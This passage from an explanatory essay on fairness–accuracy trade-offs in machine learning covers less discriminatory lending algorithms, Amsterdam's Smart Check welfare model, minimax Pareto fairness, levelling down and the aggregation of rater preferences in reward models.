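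Label bias can also make fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. Suppose again that ten of the 70 recorded defaulters in group B had paid their debts, and that Rule 2 refuses all ten while Rule 3 approves them. Judged by what really happened, the accuracy of Rule 2 falls from 85% to 80%, and that of Rule 3 rises from 73% to 78%. Closing the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 12 points according to the records, but by only 2 points in reality. If Rule 3 had refused the same ten people, however, the real loss would still be 12 points. Bad records make the measured loss unreliable, but they do not prove that the true loss is small. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes an earlier study at the City of Amsterdam that compared several fairness algorithms and concluded that the trade-off depends mainly on the quality of the initial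 data.

### Less discriminatory algorithms

A developer may be able to narrow a gap between groups without losing accuracy, because many different models can be about equally accurate and some will have smaller gaps than others. Retraining on a slightly different sample, or with a different random starting point, can change who gets a loan without changing how many decisions are correct. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

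This matters in American disparate-impact cases. The plaintiff shows that a practice affects groups differently, and the company replies that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the need equally well with less disparity. When the alternative is a model, lawyers and researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm, and the plaintiff must show that it dominates the company's model.

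Laufer and colleagues asked when such an alternative exists. They measured a rule's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the relative cost of false positives. If the decision maker may use chance, an alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists exactly when the original rule's U is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (gap in base rates).

Here n₁ is the size of the group with the higher base rate, n₂ is the size of the other group, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative outcomes. For the 200 loan applicants, with all mistakes counted equally, the limit is an accuracy of 85%. Rule 2 reaches this limit. A lender that knew every outcome could approve 40 of the repayers in group A, and all 30 repayers plus 10 defaulters in group B. With this selection rate of 40% in both groups, 80% of its decisions would be correct in group A and 90%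 in group B, the same as under Rule 2.

Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that no lender knows every outcome, and that perhaps no model could pick out those people from their incomes and debts. But their theorem shows that different base rates alone force a choice between accuracy and a smaller gap only when a model is already very accurate, so lenders with less accurate models cannot use base rates alone as an excuse.

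A company might also argue that finding a less discriminatory algorithm is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and so hard in the worst case, even with full knowledge of the population. But a company can efficiently get very close to the smallest possible gap, so the difficulty mostly disappears if the law asks only for noticeably better alternatives.

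The researchers tested a simple search on the income data. They trained up to 100 models, each on a new random sample from the training set, and kept the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of people. As the number of models grew, the gap fell on average for people used for neither training nor selection, with no loss of usefulness.

The separate set matters because a plaintiff or a company can nearly always find a model that looks better on data it has already seen. In an extreme case, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its reasonably projected performance on future applicants, which leaves courts to judge what is reasonable. They do not settle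 whether a company should be liable if two models looked identical before launch and the one it didn't choose turned out to have a smaller gap on later data.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) turns the question of whether a better alternative exists into a statistical test. It sets a stricter standard by requiring the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. It cites a test that, given enough data, almost never reports an alternative where none exists and almost always detects one whose advantage is large enough to matter in practice. Most earlier work looked for better versions of one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes also comparing different types, with mortgage lending as its test case.

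### What lenders do with the alternatives

American lenders have searched for such models for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about these searches. Most of those who described a search used a crude method, removing one input feature at a time and retraining. A few lenders generated thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance.

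Many lenders accepted almost no loss in model performance. One interviewee described modellers who had a model scoring 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from repayers, and who rejected an alternative scoring 0.49. Yet lenders routinely let a model's performance fall by more than that before they retrain it. The same interviewee asked why a drop of 2.5% or 5% was acceptable when a model was aging but not when it would reduce a disparity. The inconsistency suggests that some of the resistance has little to do with the business value of accuracy. Executives decided whether a smaller disparity was worth the loss in performance, and they could overrule the fair-lending team.

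Many lenders searching for fairer models also kept data on race from the people who built them, for fear of disparate treatment. At some firms the builders could not see the test results either, so they learned that a model had failed but not why. One institution gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could run it, in case repeated runs revealed applicants' race indirectly. Rodolfa and colleagues had to use separate cut-offs for each group because every uncorrected model in their first test had a significant disparity. A lender that chooses only among models built without data on race may find that none is fair enough.

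Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the 2026 change to federal credit rules that removed the effects test, so they describe what lenders did under pressure that has since weakened.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam pursued several objectives at once with Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than its caseworkers. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so a wrong flag harmed the applicant. The city published unusually detailed results. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and gives the technical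 details in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. When they tested it on real applications from 2021 and 2022, the results for people with and without Dutch nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
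|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on all other applicants by the other three. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

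The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among those who had not deserved it, they did the reverse. On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

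The theorems show that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the criteria exactly. Such a model can still sometimes improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. A lender that approved only 10 repayers and 10 defaulters in group B, for example, could narrow the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and precision together by switching to Rule 1. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the Pareto front. Nobody established that Smart Check was there, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed.

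*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. That looked good enough for a live trial, and in mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, the opposite of the original pattern. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

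More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the whole welfare population. The cut-off was therefore too low, which explains some of these results, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Part of it may be chance, because there were few applications. The labels were also doubtful, since the city admitted that caseworkers' judgements of what deserved investigation were subjective. The correction worked on applications from 2021 and 2022 but failed on those from 2023. Amsterdam found this out only when real applicants were involved, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues had tested their corrections on later data several times.

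In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives the model's status as "out of use". The advantages listed there still include treating groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff.

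Bias remained in the process after the pilot stopped, since the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the old process was also an option, with its own accuracy and disparities between groups. But the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

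### What the front leaves open

A Pareto front covers only the options that someone has measured, and it depends on how they chose to measure success. A different measure can change it completely. For the lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, Rule 2 breaks even, with 72 good loans and 12 bad ones. Rules 1 and 3 lose money. Refusing everyone also breaks even, and it has no gap. It therefore dominates the other three rules when the lender counts profit, although it did very badly when the lender counted correct decisions. New data or another type of model can change the front just as much.

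Someone also has to choose a point on the front. No optimisation method can determine whether giving up 12 points of accuracy is worth narrowing the gap by 28 points. The law on less discriminatory algorithms doesn't settle this either, because a lender is liable for using a dominated model but never has to give up accuracy for a smaller gap. A lawyer at a bank told Black and colleagues much the same thing, doubting that lenders had to make unprofitable decisions.

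Some people reject choosing a point because they regard fairness as a constraint that no gain in accuracy can outweigh. The cap method may seem to express this view, and it often selects the same model as a weighted sum, but the two can differ when circumstances change. Suppose a lender treats each point of the gap as worth half a point of accuracy and therefore picks Rule 3. If better data then raised the accuracy of Rule 2 to 90%, the lender would switch, and the gap would go from zero to 28 points. A lender bound by a cap of 20 points could not switch to Rule 2 however accurate it became, which is the protection a right is meant to give someone refused a loan because of her group.

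Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and advocates who advised the city, took this position. In March 2022, after three meetings with the developers, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the method disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had won some changes, including the removal of age from the model, but did not think further changes could resolve its objection.

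The difficulty for this view is deciding what the constraint forbids. Neither caseworkers nor models can satisfy every group criterion at once, so someone who treats all the criteria as absolute must object to nearly any way of selecting people. Someone who instead allows a limited disparity between groups must explain why the limit is not lower, and will usually have to point to how a lower limit would hurt other objectives. The view is more convincing for a few prohibitions, such as the ban on deliberately refusing people loans because of their race, which a lender can always obey.

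Critics of Smart Check also objected to the options the city considered. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but she and other advocates thought the city should have worked on the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on welfare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, a university news article, would start with the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". She also suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. The city's Pareto front covered only ways of choosing whom to investigate, so none of these proposals could appear on it.

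## When the objectives are people: worst-off groups, welfare and levelling down

Amsterdam's objectives for its welfare model were outcomes the city wanted, such as fewer investigations and smaller gaps between groups. An analyst could instead have defined one objective for each group of applicants, measuring how well the model served that group.

The objectives in a trade-off can be values held by whoever chooses the model, such as accuracy and parity, and fairness is then one of those values. They can also be the interests of people, users or groups, and fairness is then a matter of how the model distributes losses among them. The mathematics of dominance and weights is the same in both cases, but the moral questions differ. A lender can defend caring more about accuracy than about a small gap between groups, but it would need a much better reason to count a mistake about someone in group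 A twice as heavily as the same mistake about someone in group B.

### Two readings of the loan rules

A model's average loss on the members of one group is its group risk. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the group risk is simply the group's error rate:

| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Gap | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 80% |
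| Rule 2 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 85% |
| Rule 3 | 20% | 34% | 14 points | 73% |

If the lender's objectives are accuracy and a small gap in error rates, neither rule dominates the other, because Rule 2 is more accurate and Rule 1 has the smaller gap. If the objectives are instead the two groups' error rates, Rule 2 dominates Rule 1, because it makes ten fewer mistakes in group B and no more in group A. Switching from Rule 2 to Rule 1 for the sake of equality would be what philosophers call levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains.

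### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's risk as a separate objective. For a model h with loss function ℓ, the risk of group a is

r_a(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | A = a].

They first discard every model that another model dominates on these risks. From the rest, they choose one with the smallest value of

max over a of r_a(h),

the risk of the worst-served group. Discarding dominated models matters because Rules 1 and 2 have the same worst error rate, 20%, so a lender that looked only at the worst group could pick either.

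An undominated model that serves all groups equally well satisfies this criterion, but if no such model exists, the criterion allows a gap between groups. A policymaker who insists on equality can still worsen the minimax model's predictions for the better-served groups. Doing this to Rule 2 would raise group B's error rate to 20%, the same as under Rule 1. Martinez and colleagues prove that no model with equal risks can do better for any group than the minimax model worsened in this way.

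With two groups, the undominated model with the smallest gap is also best for the worse-served group, but with three groups these can be different models. Suppose one model has error rates of 10%, 20% and 19% for the three groups, and another has 13%, 21% and 14%. The second has a smaller gap between its best- and worst-served groups (8 percentage points instead of 10) but a higher worst error rate (21% instead of 20%).

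To find the minimax model, the researchers' algorithm repeatedly trains models on a weighted sum of the group risks:

1. It starts with some set of weights, such as equal ones, and trains a model.
2. It looks for groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk found so far.
3. It shifts weight toward those groups and trains again. For example, two equal weights of 0.5 might become 0.75 for the worse-served group and 0.25 for the other.
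4. It keeps the model with the lowest worst-group risk, and makes smaller shifts when it stops finding improvements.

Weighted sums can miss models where the Pareto front dips inward, but Martinez and colleagues prove that this does not happen if the risks and the set of available models are convex, meaning roughly that the lender can blend any two models and the blend is no worse than the average of the two. The algorithm needs people's groups during training but not when the finished model makes decisions. (The robust training method of Hashimoto and colleagues also protects the worst-off, without using group labels at all.)

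In the most striking test, the researchers predicted from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they in fact survived:

| Method | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, worst group | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
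| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted for equality | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax model lowered overall accuracy by 13 points but raised the worst group's accuracy by more than 50. The adjustment in the last row comes close to pure levelling down. It narrowed the gap, but it lowered the average accuracy of the eight groups from 78.3% to 72.3% and did not improve the worst group's accuracy.

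Much of the improvement probably came from correctly predicting more deaths, since ordinary training did badly on patients who died and the researchers had defined the groups partly by survival. On income data, with groups defined only by sex and ethnicity, the worst group's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 80.9%, less than the variation between runs. The method helps most when ordinary training does badly on some group. It also assumes that discrimination has not affected the recorded outcomes, so it does not protect against label bias.

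### Sums, products and worst cases

Minimax is only one way to combine the losses of several groups. Suppose the lender trains two more models, Rule 4 and Rule 5, which make these numbers of mistakes among the 100 applicants in each group:

| | Mistakes, group A | Mistakes, group B | Total | Worst group | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 × 10 = 400 |
| Rule 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 × 20 = 800 |
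| Rule 4 | 17 | 16 | 33 | 17 | 43 × 14 = 602 |
| Rule 5 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 24 | 36 × 23 = 828 |

Rule 2 is best under a plain sum because it makes the fewest mistakes. Rule 4 is best under minimax because it is best for the worst-served group. Rule 4 is also best under leximin, which compares the worst-served groups first and breaks ties by comparing the next worst.

The Nash product multiplies the groups' gains over a baseline. Here the baseline is refusing everyone, which makes 60 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B. Rule 5 has the highest product because the product depends on proportional changes. Compared with Rule 2, Rule 5 raises group B's gain by 15% and lowers group A's by only 10%. A different baseline can change the result. If the lender measured gains from a model that got every decision wrong, Rule 2 would have the highest product.

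None of these four methods gives a reason to prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2. They rank the other rules differently because they reflect different moral views about how much group B should lose to help group A. Moving from Rule 2 to Rule 4 means three fewer mistakes for group A and six more for group B. Under minimax, the move would be justified even with nine more mistakes for group B, since its total of 19 would still be lower than group A's 20 under Rule 2. Under a plain sum, the move would be unjustified even if group A were already much worse off. Prioritarians fall between the two, giving extra but not unlimited weight to benefits for the worse-off.

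Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that any set of lending decisions implies weights on different people's welfare, even if the lender never thinks about them. They can calculate the weights that would make those decisions the best ones. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much that person gains at the margin. Suppose a loan would do twice as much good for an applicant in group B as for one in group A. A lender that is indifferent about which of the two to approve then acts as if welfare in group A counted twice as much as welfare in group B.

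### A stricter constraint that helps nobody

Hu and Chen also examine how tightening a fairness constraint affects each group's welfare, which they measure as the share of its members who receive a favorable decision. Suppose a lender approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B, and a stricter limit on the gap between these rates leads it to approve 40% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 10, but both groups get fewer loans.

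The paper proves that this can happen with a support vector machine, a model that separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary. The constraint caps the covariance between people's group and their position relative to the boundary. As the cap tightens, the boundary moves, but the decision about an applicant changes only when the boundary crosses her. Between crossings, the developer's losses grow and no applicant benefits. At some crossings, someone loses an approval and nobody else gains one.

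A developer who always prefers the model with the stricter fairness constraint will sometimes choose one that is worse for the developer and for both groups. Hu and Chen found examples in the standard data on American incomes. Their theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are, and they cap a covariance that is only a proxy for the gap in approvals between the groups. Still, the result shows that a smaller gap is not evidence that anyone is better off.

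### Levelling down in practice

Methods that equalize rates tend to level down because developers usually pick the most accurate of the many ways to make two rates equal. As Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, changing the decisions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy the least. Both groups contain such cases, so the method improves the worse-served group's rate a little and worsens the other group's a little until the two are equal.

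They illustrate the harm with a system that screens for lung cancer. To put numbers on their example, suppose it catches 90% of future cases among white patients and 70% among Black patients. The developers can raise the second figure to 80% by flagging more Black patients in doubtful cases, but this causes more false alarms. To equalize the rates without adding any further false alarms, they would have to stop flagging some white patients. The system would then miss 200 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, instead of 100, without catching any more cases among Black patients.

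Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case the method raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. They acknowledge that this loss may have been necessary. A programme with a fixed number of places, like the one for 500 people in Kansas, can help one group only by taking places from another. But developers usually report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show whether any group lost or whether that loss was needed to help another.

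Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. Lowering one group's rate doesn't help meet another group's minimum, so a developer has no incentive to do it. On the income data, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the level that ordinary demographic parity would give them and left men's unchanged, which reduced accuracy less than parity did. Raising women's rate all the way to men's reduced accuracy more. These results are from the training data, so they may hold less exactly for new people.

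The best evidence from a system in real use comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to make the mix of people who see each housing ad closer to the mix eligible to see it. Its system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to achieve this. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system switched on for one ad in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the mix was within the settlement's 10% limit with the system on and outside it without the system.

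But the ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad, which the researchers expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable. Each test ad had a $20 budget for one day, and none advertised housing.

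The settlement also measures balance by counting views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced by sex. A regulator who had listed the users' interests as the objectives would be unlikely to have chosen that measure.

### Whether equality can matter when nobody gains

Many people see levelling down as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Temkin considers a world where half the people are blind and another where everyone is. The second is more equal, but most people find it abominable to suggest that this makes it better in even one respect.

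Temkin traces the force of the levelling-down objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse or better than another if there is no one for whom it is worse or better. He rejects the Slogan, partly because it also conflicts with the idea that people should fare as they deserve. It seems wrong for the wicked to prosper more than the good, even if no alternative would be better for anyone. Without the Slogan, an egalitarian can say that undeserved inequality is unfair, and that unfairness is bad even when it harms nobody. She can still oppose blinding the sighted for the sake of equality by holding that equality is one value among several and that the harm far outweighs it.

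Ramsay defends the Slogan and argues that freedom, rights and virtue can all be explained by how they affect people, whereas equality of outcome cannot. But even if Temkin is right, his argument gives little support to Rule 1. Egalitarians like Temkin object to some people being worse off than others through no fault of their own. A difference in error rates might not be that kind of inequality, and if it is, ten additional mistakes are a lot to accept in order to remove it.

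O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, offers egalitarians a more practical answer. He thinks inequality is bad because it harms relations between people: it stigmatizes those at the bottom, lets some dominate others, weakens self-respect and encourages servility. These reasons can favour equality even when nobody gains money or goods from it, but they can also count against a particular way of achieving it.

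Two American cases described by Mittelstadt and colleagues show the difference. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The closure denied pools to everyone equally, but it expressed contempt for Black residents and deepened the stigma. Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. That also took something away from everyone, but the county did it to support the couples' claim to equal status.

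By this standard, a developer might justify withholding an accurate model from the groups it serves well until it works for everyone else, because this would put commercial pressure on the company to improve it. Secretly adding errors to the model would not improve anyone's standing. Relational reasons for equality thus depend on what an institution does and how people understand its actions, which error rates do not measure.

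### What a group's loss should measure

All this has assumed that a mistake harms the group it concerns. Yet Rule 2, which makes the fewest mistakes about group B, also approves the fewest of its members. Group A's results are the same under all three rules, so which one is best depends entirely on how we measure group B's interests:

| Measure for group B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
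| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Applicants approved | 38% | 28% | 56% |
| Repayers approved | 80% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Average change in credit score | −3 points | +12 points | −25.5 points |

Rule 2 dominates the others if the groups care about errors or credit scores, but Rule 3 does if they care about getting loans, which is Hu and Chen's measure. A regulator who set a minimum approval rate of 56% for each group would choose Rule 3 and call it levelling up. By the credit-score model of Liu and colleagues, however, Rule 3 would leave group B worse off on average than no lending at all.

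Error rates are a reasonable measure of people's interests when every mistake hurts the person concerned, as when a doctor relies on a wrong diagnosis. But they are a poor measure in lending, because a mistaken approval affects the borrower differently from a mistaken refusal. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes this criticism of minimax fairness, which assumes that harm comes only from inaccuracy or high loss. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) likewise calls it naive to treat the principle of helping the worst-off as maximizing the lowest accuracy of any group.

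A developer can define the group risks using any measure of harm, not only error rates, including the cost of a default to the borrower's family or the time an innocent defendant spends in jail. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends choosing such a measure of utility first, and combining equality with a baseline below which no group may fall. Setting the baseline at what each group already has would rule out levelling down, but it would also protect advantages that a group should never have had. The choice of baseline therefore needs as much justification as the choice of measure.

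### Clients and raters

This problem also arises when the parties are users of a shared system rather than groups defined by race or sex. In federated learning, several clients, such as banks or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends out the current model, each client improves it on its own data, and the server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. The resulting model can work well for the large clients but poorly for a small one.

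Suppose a large bank with 900 applicants and a small one with 100 share a model that misjudges 8% of the large bank's applicants and 40% of the small bank's. To protect the worst-served client, the server can give more weight to whichever bank reports the higher loss, much as Martinez and colleagues' algorithm does with groups. If this changes the error rates to 12% and 20%, the model makes 20 fewer mistakes about the small bank's applicants and 36 more about the large bank's.

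Whether that is fair depends on who the parties are. A small bank may agree to cooperate with a larger one only if its interests are protected. For applicants, though, this protection means that a mistake counts for more at the small bank. A client's average can also hide a minority of its customers whom the model serves badly. And a client whose data are full of errors will have high losses and be given extra weight that does no good.

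If no model could get below 20% for the small bank, requiring equal error rates would be even worse. Than's 2026 bound on the loss under equality holds for any non-negative loss and any division of the population, so it applies to clients as well as to racial groups. Here it implies an overall error rate of at least 20%, compared with 12.8% under the minimax model. The large bank's applicants would face another 72 mistakes without any benefit to the small bank's applicants.

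Developers of language models have a similar problem with people who disagree about what a good answer is. In the usual method, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the predicted chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is

1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores. A single reward model blends everyone's preferences, so the majority tends to prevail. Suppose 70% of raters like brief answers and 30% like detailed ones, and a developer learns separate scores for the two camps:

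| Style of answer | Score, majority | Score, minority | Average, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Summary, then details | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Detailed | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

The average favours brief answers, while the minimax approach favours a summary followed by details, because the less satisfied camp then scores 6 instead of 2. But the formula uses only differences between scores, so it would predict the same choices if 6 were added to all of the minority's scores. The minority would then score brief answers at 8, and the minimax approach would choose those instead. The scores alone can't justify the compromise, because the raters' comparisons don't show which set of scores is right.

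A Nash product avoids part of this difficulty because it multiplies the camps' gains over a baseline, such as the answers the model gave before training. Adding a constant to one camp's scores leaves its gains unchanged, and doubling its scores doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same in both cases. But the developer still has to justify the baseline and decide whether each camp should count equally or in proportion to its size.

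The developer may not need a compromise if each user can have their own version of a model. If users share one model, somebody also has to judge which preferences deserve protection. For example, a minority that wants more detailed answers has a reasonable claim, but being the least satisfied group does not entitle a minority to answers that insult other users.

### What each list can hide

A list of objective values may not show who bears the loss. Rule 2 has 85% accuracy and a 10-point gap in error rates, and it makes mistakes about 20% of group A and 10% of group B. A model with those two error rates reversed would have the same accuracy and the same gap. A lender that compared only those two values would be indifferent between the models, even though people in group B would face twice the error rate under the second.

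Listing how each person fares makes that difference visible, but it requires a measure of people's interests that can be compared between them. Error rates can be compared, but they may not measure anything people care about. Welfare is closer to what people care about but much harder to compare. Group averages also leave out differences among members, such as when a lender refuses a strong applicant and approves a weaker one from the same group.

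Group risks and group welfare do not show how a lender reached its decisions. Two lenders could approve the same people, one by examining their finances and the other by using postcodes to keep out group B. Their vectors of group risks would be identical, but the applicants whom the second lender refused because of their race would have a complaint that those refused by the first would not.
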